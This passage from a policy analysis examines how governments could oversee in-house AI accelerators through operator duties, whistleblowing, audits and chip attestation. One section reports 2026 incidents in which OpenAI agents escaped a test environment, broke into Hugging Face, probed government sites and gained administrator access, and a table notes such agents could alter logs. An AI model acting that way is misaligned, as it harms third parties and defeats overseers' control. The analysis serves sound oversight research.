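| Report large training runs | Executive Order 14110; the EU's AI Act has related duties | US order revoked; EU law enacted |
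| Identify customers | US customer-identification rule for cloud providers | Proposed in January 2024, not enacted |
| Keep tamper-evident logs | The same rule would require records, but not tamper-evident ones | Proposed, not enacted |
| Secure sites | Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their protections | Revoked |
| Admit auditors | Illinois SB 315; White House accord of September 2026 | Annual audits from 2028 in Illinois; the accord is voluntary |
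| Stop service on order | The customer-identification rule, for some foreign customers | Proposed, not enacted |

The duty to register clusters fits in-house accelerators best. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, whether or not they rented it out. The order covered machines in a single data center that were connected at over 100 gigabits per second and had a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second.

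The Department of Commerce proposed a detailed version in the Federal Register (2024) that raised the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second. The Department did not specify which number format to use for the 10^20 threshold. A full pod of Ironwood TPUs peaks at about 4.3 × 10^19 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit numbers, so one pod would fall below the threshold in either format. If fast enough links joined several pods, it would take three to exceed the threshold at 8 bits and five at 16 bits. A rule meant to cover in-house fleets would have to specify the format, and probably also how to count pods that an operator could connect later.

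The same draft would have made companies report every quarter on any training run of more than 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the finished model and safety test results, and given the company 30 days to answer. To oversee the chips themselves, a regulator would also want to know which clusters a run had used, so it could compare the company's account of the run with the register.

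The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. A full Ironwood pod running at peak 16-bit speed would pass it within a week and would reach the US threshold in about 54 days. According to Ansari, a developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold has to assess and reduce the model's serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties concern the model and its developer, and apply whether the developer owns or rents its chips.

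The proposed customer-identification rule would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of each foreign customer and of anyone who owns at least 25% of that customer or exercises substantial control over it. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who train large models. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Google and Amazon rent out their own chips, so they would have to comply for their foreign TPU and Trainium customers. Separate export rules may limit which foreign customers they can serve.

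Providers would have to keep the identity records for at least two years after a customer closed its account. Ordinary records are easy to alter, so an in-house operator would need a log that exposes later changes. One common method is to store in each new entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, the code stored in the next one no longer matches it. The operator could still rewrite the whole log, so it would have to give the latest code to an outsider at regular intervals. The method cannot detect an entry that was false from the start.

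A government would regulate site security mostly by setting standards. Executive Order 14110 made developers describe how they protected their models, which is weaker than requiring a particular level of protection. Heim and colleagues point out that US law already sets security requirements for data centers that handle health records or information about weapons. A government could set similar requirements for sites with large in-house fleets, where good security would also help prevent theft of the chips.

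Regulators have more than one legal route to an audit. The Defense Production Act, the statute behind the reporting duties, lets officials inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. The Department of Commerce could request an audit of a provider's identity checks under the customer-identification rule. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The White House accord also covers outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), six companies signed the accord, including Google and Meta but not Amazon or Microsoft. An audit would replace a chip-level feature only if it covered the chips and their use, not just safety policies.

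An operator's equivalent of an off-switch is to stop service, but US law gives the government little power to order this. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the Secretary of Commerce could prohibit or set conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later, and the powers they reviewed did not cover dangerous models developed in the United States. Google can switch off its TPUs without new hardware, but the government would probably need a new statute to order this before any harm occurred.

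### Speed and cost

A legal duty can apply to chips that are already in use. The Department of Commerce sent AI developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, less than three months after Biden signed the order. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop an on-chip meter that counts operations, and that the meter would take another 4 years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Some in-house designers might be faster, since Meta plans a new chip about every six months, but the TPUs and Trainium chips already installed could gain only features that can be added through new software or attached components.

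The paperwork would also take little time. The department estimated that its quarterly reporting rule would take the affected companies a combined 5,000 hours of work a year. It expected the thresholds to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. The estimate covers only reporting, so site security, better logs and audits would cost extra. Still, Petrie and Aarne's research program for sealed hardware would cost $10 million to $100 million before anyone had installed a device.

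A legal duty is also easier to correct than a hardware feature. Within a year of the order, the department proposed a new connection speed for its cluster definition, and it planned to keep updating the thresholds as technology advanced. If a chipmaker had built the first threshold into its circuits, the old chips would have kept it.

But a government can also quickly revoke a rule that was quick to impose. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. A meter in a chip would have survived the change of president, but it would have been of little use to the government unless a law still required the operator to hand over the readings. A statute would last longer than an executive order but take longer to pass, so regulating the operator has the largest advantage in speed when it is done by executive order, which is easier to revoke.

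Ansari concludes that the order at least showed that governments can administer reporting based on computing power, but notes that nobody has tested how accurate such reports are when a company is trying to evade the rules. Supporters of operator obligations therefore have good evidence that companies can report on their chips, but very little evidence that an evasive company would do so truthfully.

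### When the operator has no customer

Most existing duties apply to developers or customers, and neither category quite fits a company that trains its own model on its own chips. The proposed customer-identification rule defines a customer as someone who contracts with a cloud provider for an account. Google needs no such contract to train Gemini on its own chips, and Meta does not rent out its chips. The rule would also not cover most American developers that rent chips. For example, it would not apply to Anthropic's use of roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana if Amazon established that Anthropic and its owners were US persons.

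Other duties partly fill this gap. Executive Order 14110 based the duty to report a cluster on possessing it, and the duty to report a training run on developing the model. Google does both, so it would have had to report both even if it had no customers. A new law could likewise apply to anyone who holds enough accelerators.

Lawmakers could also define internal use as a service to a customer. Heim and colleagues count companies such as Meta as compute providers and say that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. The division that runs Google's data centers might then have to open an account for each team that trains models, record the team's chip-hours, and report its large runs, as it would for an outside company. Regulators would also get a figure they now lack for how Google divides its chips between its own AI laboratory and its cloud customers.

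Internal accounts might even contain more detail than external ones. A cloud provider normally cannot inspect a customer's code or training data, so it cannot confirm what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Because Google can inspect its own code and data, the law could require it to report what data it used and which safety tests it ran.

A legal definition cannot create a second company with its own records. A regulator can compare Anthropic's report with Amazon's when Anthropic trains on Amazon's chips, but when Google trains on its own TPUs, both reports come from Google. Heim and colleagues recognize that a company in this position has an unusually strong incentive to report falsely. They suggest whistleblower protection, direct inspections and possibly revocable operating licenses. They also call for research into technical evidence, such as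 mathematical proofs that would let a regulator verify, without entering a data center, how much computing a company had used.

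## Whether the operator is one of the parties the rules must constrain

Operator obligations work best when the operator is monitoring someone else. Google designs the TPU, runs the data centers that hold it, develops the Gemini models and is one of its own largest customers, so a duty to monitor large users would partly require Google to monitor itself. Epoch AI's estimates imply that between a fifth and a half of Google's computing power was going to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, at the end of 2025.

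Meta is in the same position. Amazon and Microsoft differ somewhat, because Anthropic and OpenAI, the best-known developers that use their chips, are separate companies. But Heim and colleagues treat close partners much like a single company, since both profit from rapid progress in AI and could agree on a false report.

Regulating the operator is easiest to justify when the threat is a smuggler or a suspicious customer, because the operator is then the regulator's natural ally. The clearest case for built-in features is an operator that lies. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, want to make dangerous training technically infeasible as well as illegal, so that nobody has to trust the company running the chips.

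### Seven parties a rule might guard against

| Party | Is an operator obligation enough? | Does a chip-level feature add anything? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief or smuggler | Mostly | A little | The operator wants to keep its chips. An expiring license would make a stolen chip less useful. |
| Barred customer | Mostly | Very little | The operator can check who the customer is. A chip cannot tell who is paying for its time. |
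| Dishonest employee | Mostly | Some | Management and the regulator both want to catch the employee. One administrator would find hardware checks harder to disable. |
| Operator's management | Probably for reporting duties, but not for limits on training | Yes, if management cannot falsify it | Management writes the reports and controls the evidence behind them. |
| Host government | No | Some | It can give orders to local staff or seize the site. A chip that needs a license from abroad would eventually stop. |
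| Operator's home government | Not in an agreement between states | Yes, if the rival state can check the design | It can excuse or even order a breach of its own rules. |
| AI agents acting without authorization | Mostly, if the operator monitors them well | A little | The operator has to contain them. Agents with administrator access could alter ordinary logs. |

Operators have a motive to serve barred customers, who bring in revenue, but a law can make serving them more expensive than turning them away. A barred customer might still deceive the operator by using a shell company, and a feature in the chip would not help, because the chip holds no information about who owns that company.

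Employees are a risk even at companies with a lot to protect. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of Reuters reporting, court documents accuse an OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 of planting a recording device in a conference room for executives. The accusation is unproven and concerns information, not chips, but it illustrates why a company would willingly enforce rules against its own staff, since it would be the main victim if they broke them.

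### What management could gain by lying

A company's reasons to under-report a training run depend on what an honest report would lead to. Under Executive Order 14110, the government could ask questions about a run, but reporting the run did not stop it. Lying would have saved the company some paperwork and kept its plans private. The company would gain more by lying if a report led to compulsory safety tests, which could delay a release while a competitor caught up. If the law banned runs above a certain size, lying would let the company train a model the law forbids. Management therefore has much less reason to evade a reporting duty than a cap.

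The easiest lie would leave the number of chips and hours unchanged. Suppose again that five Ironwood pods perform 2.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Management could describe the job as four unrelated runs of 7 × 10^25 operations, each below the order's threshold of 10^26. Heim and colleagues compare this to structuring in banking, in which a criminal splits one transaction into several so that the bank does not automatically report it. A simple meter would not expose this lie or a false split between training and inference, but a log like flexHEG's could expose both.

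A developer could also get some of the benefit legally. Ansari cites work showing that it could train a large "teacher" model above a threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model below the threshold. Duties that apply only to released models would not cover the teacher, whether or not the developer's chips had meters.

Management could not easily hide a large run from its own staff. Researchers design it, engineers keep tens of thousands of chips working, and planners decide which other projects have to wait. But these people might never see what the company told the government, and the lawyers who wrote the report might not know that the four runs were really one. A whistleblower has to know both facts. If *n* people know both, and each has an independent probability *q* of reporting the lie, the chance that at least one of them does is

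1 − (1 − q)^n

With *q* at 1%, the chance is about 10% if 10 people know, 40% if 50 know and 87% if 200 know. These numbers are only illustrative. Employees do not decide independently, since management can choose loyal staff and colleagues influence each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check compliance with AI rules, describes whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use. It calls the programs' effectiveness unclear, however, because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. It also cites press reports that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers.

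A law could increase *n* by requiring the engineers in charge of a run to sign the report. US securities law similarly makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. But better security could reduce *n*, because restricting access to keep out spies leaves fewer people able to blow the whistle. According to Mediafax, OpenAI kept much of its code in a shared repository, where staff could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Employees warned that such broad access could expose confidential information, but it also makes a secret project harder to hide from colleagues.

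Penalties only work after someone finds the violation, and they may be small compared with the gain. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents in which its AI agents got into other organizations' systems. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court treated the 80 incidents OpenAI reported as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. Heim and colleagues estimate that the workloads they want to oversee cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, so the company could lose far more. Still, a law on training runs would probably need penalties that rose with the cost of the run.

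A technical check can work without anyone risking a career, and it can reveal a problem during the run. An executive might be able to falsify a report alone, but to build a TPU with a meter that undercounts, Google would need the help of chip designers, and perhaps of engineers at Broadcom, years before the run. Changing the firmware would be quicker and take fewer people, unless someone outside Google controlled the keys used to approve it.

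Google's role as designer complicates the usual ranking of potential cheats by ability. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. Commercial actors should be the easiest to stop, because they would mostly try to alter firmware or disguise their workloads, while Ansari associates secret flaws in the chip's design with nation states. Google is a commercial actor, but it would not need a state's resources to put a flaw in the TPU's architecture, because it designs that architecture itself.

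### How regulators supervise companies that check themselves

Companies in other industries have long checked their own compliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets large aircraft manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to approve designs on its behalf, so the agency doesn't have to employ enough engineers to check everything. An AI regulator would also be short of experts.

Boeing had this authority when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Congress kept the arrangement, but in 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on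 its behalf and made it illegal for their managers to interfere.

A regulator could similarly approve the Google engineers who certify training reports, and protect those engineers from their managers. But while the crashes made Boeing's failure obvious, an unreported training run might have no visible consequences for years, so the regulator would have fewer chances to learn that the engineers had failed.

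Bank supervisors depend less on delegates. Federal examiners work permanently inside the largest US banks and can read their internal records. The law also restricts a bank's dealings with its own affiliates, such as loans. Loans to any one affiliate generally cannot exceed 10% of the bank's capital and surplus, and they must be on market terms.

Heim and colleagues suggest comparable rules to keep compute providers sufficiently independent of the developers they serve, and add that antitrust law could limit the closest partnerships. For Google, this might mean separating the managers who report on the data centers from those who want Gemini finished quickly. But even close supervision has limits. Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission over more than a decade, while federal examiners worked inside the bank.

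AI companies have begun to let outsiders assess their systems, but on terms the companies help to set. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. An assessor who needed OpenAI's consent would be unlikely to find a training run that OpenAI wanted to hide, whereas a bank examiner can choose which loans to inspect without the bank's consent.

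Built-in instruments can fail in the same way when the company under suspicion designs them. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Its instruments and software were inside the product, as a TPU's meter would be. Researchers discovered the difference by driving some of the cars on ordinary roads with their own measuring equipment. These cases suggest that a regulator should care more about who controls a check than about whether a person or a circuit performs it.

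### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about operators

Even an honest company can report only what it knows. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models in an environment it intended to be isolated. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days.

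Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed that models were reaching the open internet from the test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which describes OpenAI's own technical report. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. OpenAI traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued.

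In another case, an OpenAI agent probed an Australian government website in June, but OpenAI learned of it only in August, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. Transluce, an outside research laboratory, found similar activity going back to at least March. A duty to report known incidents would have produced no report on the Australian case for two months. In May and June, such a duty would have helped only if it had also required the team that saw the problem to tell someone with the power to stop the test.

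The Next Web points out that European reporting rules might not have covered the model that carried out most of the work. CyberScoop describes it as an internal research model, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that only a small number of employees used. Operator obligations that begin when a model reaches the public would not cover this kind of system.

The incidents are weaker evidence about accelerators. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, and the failure was mostly in a developer's control over its software rather than an operator's count of its chips. The agents did not move any chips or need an unusual number of them, so a location check or a simple meter would probably have shown nothing wrong. Google and Meta, which run their own accelerators, have also reported agents that went out of control, according to CNN, but that does not mean they had lost track of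 their hardware.

Hardware could help in one respect, by protecting logs from AI agents. California alleges that some agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. An agent with that access might be able to change ordinary logs, but it would have more trouble changing records signed by a separate security chip. Containing the agents is the more direct remedy. OpenAI has said it will restrict network access during tests and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop, and a law could require every operator to take such measures.

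None of this establishes bad faith. A slow investigation can delay disclosure just as concealment can, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was trying to balance transparency with understanding clearly what had happened. OpenAI itself told California's attorney general about the 80 incidents. In September 2026 it also published six reports of concerning model behavior alongside a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. California claims that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing, but no court has ruled on the claim.

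Outsiders know only about the cases that OpenAI reported or that somebody else detected, so its openness about these incidents does not prove that it disclosed everything. The incidents are therefore good evidence that an operator's reports can be incomplete, but not of how often operators lie.

### What a rival state would believe

An agreement between the United States and China would have to constrain the governments as well as the companies. If Washington wanted Google to exceed an agreed training limit, it could waive any penalty and keep the training run secret, and Beijing could do the same for a Chinese company. So neither government could rely on the other's domestic regulator, even if that regulator was strict with companies that acted on their own.

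The Chinese and US governments can already compel companies to cooperate with their intelligence services. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist with intelligence work. They also note that in 2022 the US government used surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. These powers concern access to information, not false reports about computing, but each government would consider them when deciding whether to trust a company from the other country.

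Chinese cloud companies also run in-house accelerators, including Baidu's Kunlun chips and those designed by Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. If a treaty exempted accelerators that stayed with their designers, each government would have to accept what the other country's companies said about their own training runs. American officials who would reject Alibaba's account can hardly expect Chinese officials to accept Google's.

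Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. By large-scale they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. A feature in the TPU could help check declared uses, but it could not reveal a secret data center whose chips lacked the feature. Outsiders' estimates of the number of in-house chips are also too rough to rule out such a data center, and a rival state might not believe a figure the company itself published.

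Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and think each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. Only one uses features built into the chips. That layer could ultimately have the smallest margin of error, but they count untrusted suppliers among its severe security problems. The supplier of an in-house accelerator is the company under suspicion, and its government may be helping it. Ansari thinks even a state would find it impractical to alter thousands of finished chips one by one, whereas a flaw added during design or manufacturing would affect all of them. China would therefore want to examine the design of Google's TPU, which Google would be very reluctant to reveal.

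Two of the layers avoid this problem by placing separate devices outside the chips. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure physical signs of activity such as power use. Experts from both countries could examine the devices before installation, and some versions would work with existing chips. This weakens the case for built-in features even under a treaty, where that case is otherwise strongest. But the strongest taps need redesigned hardware next to the chip, and the TPU's dedicated network would probably make them harder to fit.

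The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year. It suggests offering whistleblowers asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviewing staff in neutral places. But someone who reveals a secret government-backed project to a rival country takes a much greater risk than someone who reports an employer to a regulator, so fewer people are likely to do it. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, but a third country would find it hard to check their claims.

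Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around both the built-in features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari similarly finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. A treaty that took effect soon would therefore have to rely mainly on staff, physical inspections and intelligence. Inspectors would still need operator reports as declarations to check, but could not treat them as proof.

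A treaty could use chip-level features even if they could be defeated. Ansari recommends a standard of tamper evidence, under which a state that attacked its own chips would leave traces for inspectors to find. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. To apply the tamper-evidence standard to a TPU, foreign inspectors would need to know what an unaltered TPU looks like, what software it should run and who can change that software.

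## Security hardware already in these chips and who holds its keys

Google's machines already contain security chips that identify each machine and check the software it starts with, and Amazon's servers have comparable hardware. A government that wanted governance features on in-house accelerators could therefore build on this existing equipment. But Google controls the keys and servers that its checks depend on, so people outside Google may not trust the results.

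### What Google and Amazon have installed

A machine's root of trust is the hardware component whose keys and code all its other security checks depend on. Google's is a small chip called Titan, which it first designed in 2014. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, Titan sits between a processor and the memory that holds the processor's start-up code, so it can read every byte of that code before the processor runs it. Google can pair Titan with an ordinary processor or with a machine-learning accelerator.

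Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes a second root of trust, Caliptra, an open-source block built into chips such as CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. Someone with access to a circuit board can tamper with the fairly slow connection between a separate security chip and the processor it protects. Caliptra is much harder to reach because it sits inside the processor.

Google extended this security architecture to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief, describes a "hardened TPU platform" that runs only approved software and prevents administrators from running their own commands. The brief covers the TPUs behind one privacy service, so it does not show that Google locks down every TPU this way.

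Amazon's Nitro system moves networking, storage and other support work from a server's main processor to separate cards, and adds a deliberately minimal program for dividing the server among customers. Amazon Web Services' *The components of the Nitro System* credits the cards' hardware to Annapurna Labs, so one Amazon subsidiary designs both Trainium and the hardware that secures the server around it. Amazon's engineers write the cards' firmware and can update the most critical part while the cards are running.

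In April 2024, AWS said that no Amazon employee could access the data customers send to an accelerator, including Trainium (AWSInsider, 2024). Staff can manage the servers only through a fixed set of commands. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed Nitro in 2023 and, according to AWS (2026), affirmed all of AWS's security claims. NCC Group says it reviewed the design of the administrative commands and the processes for developing and managing them, which is a narrower scope than an examination of Trainium itself.

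Customers can also get signed evidence of the software on their rented servers, and AWS says this evidence can convince any party. A regulator would need more, including evidence about the accelerator's own firmware and about servers Amazon uses itself.

Nitro also limits what Amazon, as an operator, could tell a regulator about its customers' work, to the extent that the hardware prevents Amazon from accessing that work. Amazon would still have its billing records, which contain most of the information Heim and colleagues want providers to record.

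Microsoft founded the Caliptra project with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022, but that alone does not show whether Maia uses Caliptra. For both Maia and Meta's MTIA, a regulator would need to know who certifies the chip's key, who signs its firmware and who checks its replies. If Microsoft and Meta do all of this themselves, they are in the same position as Google.

### How a machine proves what software it is running

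Remote attestation begins at the factory, where each chip gets a key that identifies it. Titan chips go through an automated process in a room with no people. Each chip generates a random secret and burns it permanently into its circuits. It uses this secret to derive a private key, which stays inside the chip, and a matching public key, which Google stores in a registry. The machine that runs the process never has access to the secret.

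When a server powers on, Titan keeps the main processor from starting while it tests its own memory and checks the signature on its own firmware. It then checks the signature on the processor's start-up code, and lets the processor start only if the signature is valid. As further programs load, the machine measures each one before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short code calculated from the program in such a way that changing a single bit gives a different result. Security chips commonly combine the measurements into one running value:

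new value = H(old value, H(next program))

Here H is the hash function. The final value depends on every program and the order in which they loaded. A malicious program that loaded early cannot remove its trace afterwards, because nobody knows how to work backwards from a hash or choose an input that restores an earlier value.

To check the machine from a distance, a verifier sends a new random challenge, as in a location check, but the chip signs it together with the running value:

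reply = signature(challenge, running value)

Without the challenge, a dishonest operator could record a good reply, change the software and resend the reply. The verifier confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine chip and that the signature covers the challenge it just sent. It then compares the running value with a list of approved software. If a Google server's record does not match what Google expects, the server cannot join the working fleet.

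The reply identifies the software but not the size of the job. An approved training program would produce the same running value whether it went on to perform 10^24 operations or 10^27. To count total operations, a regulator would still need a meter, and attestation would confirm that the meter was running the approved firmware.

### When the owner controls every check

If an outsider relied on Google's existing system, every step of the check would depend on something that Google controls.

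| What the check depends on | Who controls it for a TPU | What a dishonest Google could do | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of genuine chips | Google | Register a key that belongs to a computer program, not a chip | An outside body certifies each key |
| Firmware | Google signs it | Sign a version with a meter that undercounts | The chip requires a second signature |
| List of approved software | Google | Add the altered version | A public log of every version |
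| Server that checks the reply | Google | Report that an altered machine passed | The outsider checks the reply directly |
| Chip design | Google, with Broadcom | Build in a way around the meter | Open designs and laboratory comparison |

The registry is the least obvious weakness. The secret inside a genuine Titan chip is hard to extract, but Google could register a key whose secret it already knew. It could then imitate a TPU in software on an ordinary computer and sign any reading it liked. An outsider who trusted the registry could not tell the imitation from a real chip.

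Google built the system for a different purpose. Its list of threats includes employees with physical or software access and outside attackers, but not Google itself. NCC Group auditors Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of the TPUs behind Google's privacy service. They conclude in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the design limits the exposure of users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google could, for example, make its central server issue false authorizations to altered machines. The auditors consider this power unavoidable, because a company that builds the hardware for processing readable data can always build in a way to extract it.

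Suppose a law required TPUs to stop after a licensed amount of computing, and Google enforced the limit through firmware. Neither a customer who rented TPUs nor a thief who stole them could remove the limit, because the chips would accept only firmware that Google had signed. A single engineer at Google would probably fail too, since Google keeps the signing key for Titan's firmware offline and several people have to approve its use. But Google's management could instruct those people to sign a version without the limit, so the feature would not constrain Google itself.

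Readings from Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centers are harder for Google to falsify than readings from its own chips. Nvidia certifies the GPUs' keys and signs their firmware, so Google would normally need Nvidia's help. A foreign government might not trust Nvidia either, but it could at least question two companies.

Attestation under Google's control would still have some value against Google. A signed reading is a record that Google could not easily disown. If electricity bills or a whistleblower contradicted it, prosecutors could use it as evidence of deliberate deception. A domestic regulator could therefore get more from signed readings than from an ordinary report. A rival state would gain much less because it has no power to prosecute Google.

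### What could make the evidence credible

An outside body could certify that each key came from a real chip. Its staff would supervise the equipment that generates the keys, then sign each chip's public key. Titan chips already get their identities at an outside contractor's plant, but Google registers the equipment and stores the results. Independent certification would rule out imitation chips but would not reveal a flaw in the real chip's design. Certifying chips already in data centers would be much harder than certifying new ones.

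Google could also design the chip to reject firmware unless both Google and an outside body had signed it. The outside body would have to read the firmware first for its signature to add much. This review could delay urgent repairs and leave known security holes open in the meantime. A regulator could shorten the delay by reviewing only the meter's firmware, if Google's other firmware could not alter the meter. In a treaty, Google would be unlikely to accept a rule that let China alone block repairs to its TPUs, so a panel in which several countries could approve an update might be more practical.

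The signers would also need a way to retire old firmware. Otherwise, an operator could reinstall a signed version with a known flaw and use that flaw to bypass the meter. Titan firmware already carries a security version number, which Google raises when it fixes a vulnerability. The chip can attest to that number, so a verifier can reject a machine with outdated firmware.

A public log would make it harder for Google to hide altered software, but would not stop Google from running it. Google would add the hash of each version to a log that outsiders copied, and verifiers would reject any machine whose software was missing from it. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree, so proving that a log of *n* entries contains a given one takes about log₂ *n* hashes. For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Nobody can tell from a hash what a program does,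 so Google would also have to publish the program or let inspectors examine it.

Open designs would let outsiders look for flaws in the root of trust. Caliptra and OpenTitan are both open, and Google has contributed what it learned from Titan to OpenTitan. Google could publish the design of the root of trust and the meter while keeping the rest of the TPU secret. But an open meter inside a closed chip can count only the activity that the closed circuits pass to it, so inspectors would need to see at least those connections.

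Someone would then have to confirm that the finished chips matched the design. A laboratory can take a chip apart layer by layer, photograph its circuits and compare them with the design files. This destroys the chip, so inspectors would test only a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips differ from the design and the inspectors test *s* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is approximately

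1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, 300 Ironwood chips would cost between $2.9 million and $4.4 million, which is affordable for a treaty. If Google had made the alteration in the production design, every chip would have it and a sample of one would be enough. But the laboratory also has to recognize the alteration, which could be a small change among billions of transistors.

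### What Apple opened to researchers

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced a working system in June 2024 that includes several of these measures. When an AI request is too demanding for an iPhone, the system handles it on servers with chips that Apple designs. The iPhone sends the request only to a server whose software measurements appear in a public log.

In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a security guide and a Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools for using a Mac to study the server software. Researchers can use it to inspect each release, check the log for consistency, start a release in a simulated machine, and modify or debug it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). SecurityWeek reported that Apple also published the source code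 of selected components and offered rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for vulnerabilities.

Apple first checks the hardware during manufacture, taking high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data center, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. This comes close to outside certification, although Apple itself then issues the certificate for the server's key.

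Apple publishes quarterly reports from independent auditors on how it prepares and verifies these servers. EY (2026) judged the controls effective for the year to April 2026. Each server must pass five checks before Apple certifies its key, and several people must take part in the process. The audit did not cover Apple's AI services or the outside companies that guard some of the buildings. EY intends the report only for Apple and certain researchers and business customers. Other readers must agree not to rely on it, so a regulator would need an audit without those terms.

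Researchers have found at least one serious flaw. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private*, reports that Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, $150,000 for finding it. Selmanaj exploited a faulty check during a server's start-up to write files with the system's highest privileges, then diverted data connected with AI requests to his own machine. A flaw in approved software does not change the software's hash, so attestation alone would not reveal it. Apple learned of this one because it had given an outsider a reason to look for and report flaws.

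Apple published the source code of only some of the system's components, and researchers do not have the full design of its chips. They can study the server software in detail but still rely largely on Apple's assurance that a certified key belongs to an unaltered chip.

Apple reduced its dependence on any single hardware maker when it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers in 2026. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan chip. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation depends on roots of trust from at least two independent companies. Apple also keeps a permanent, checkable ledger of all the Google hardware in the service and decides which software its devices will trust. Apple announced the system in June, before the full set of protections was in place,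 and was phasing them in over the summer.

Google runs the data centers in this arrangement, but it cannot choose the approved software or vouch on its own for the most sensitive hardware. A regulator would want a similar separation for TPUs. However, Apple achieved it with Nvidia's GPUs, and Google would have to add another company's root of trust to the TPU platform to do the same.

### What Google opened to auditors

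Google's Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, is closer to the case of in-house accelerators because it runs on TPUs. A phone sends a request to Google, where ordinary servers pass it to a Gemini model on the hardened TPU platform. AMD's security technology isolates the ordinary servers, but the TPU servers are secured by Titan, Google's own root of trust.

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. They considered the TPU platform as part of the overall architecture, then examined other components in more detail, including the software that sets up encrypted connections and the log of approved programs. The review did not cover AMD's platform or the phone apps.

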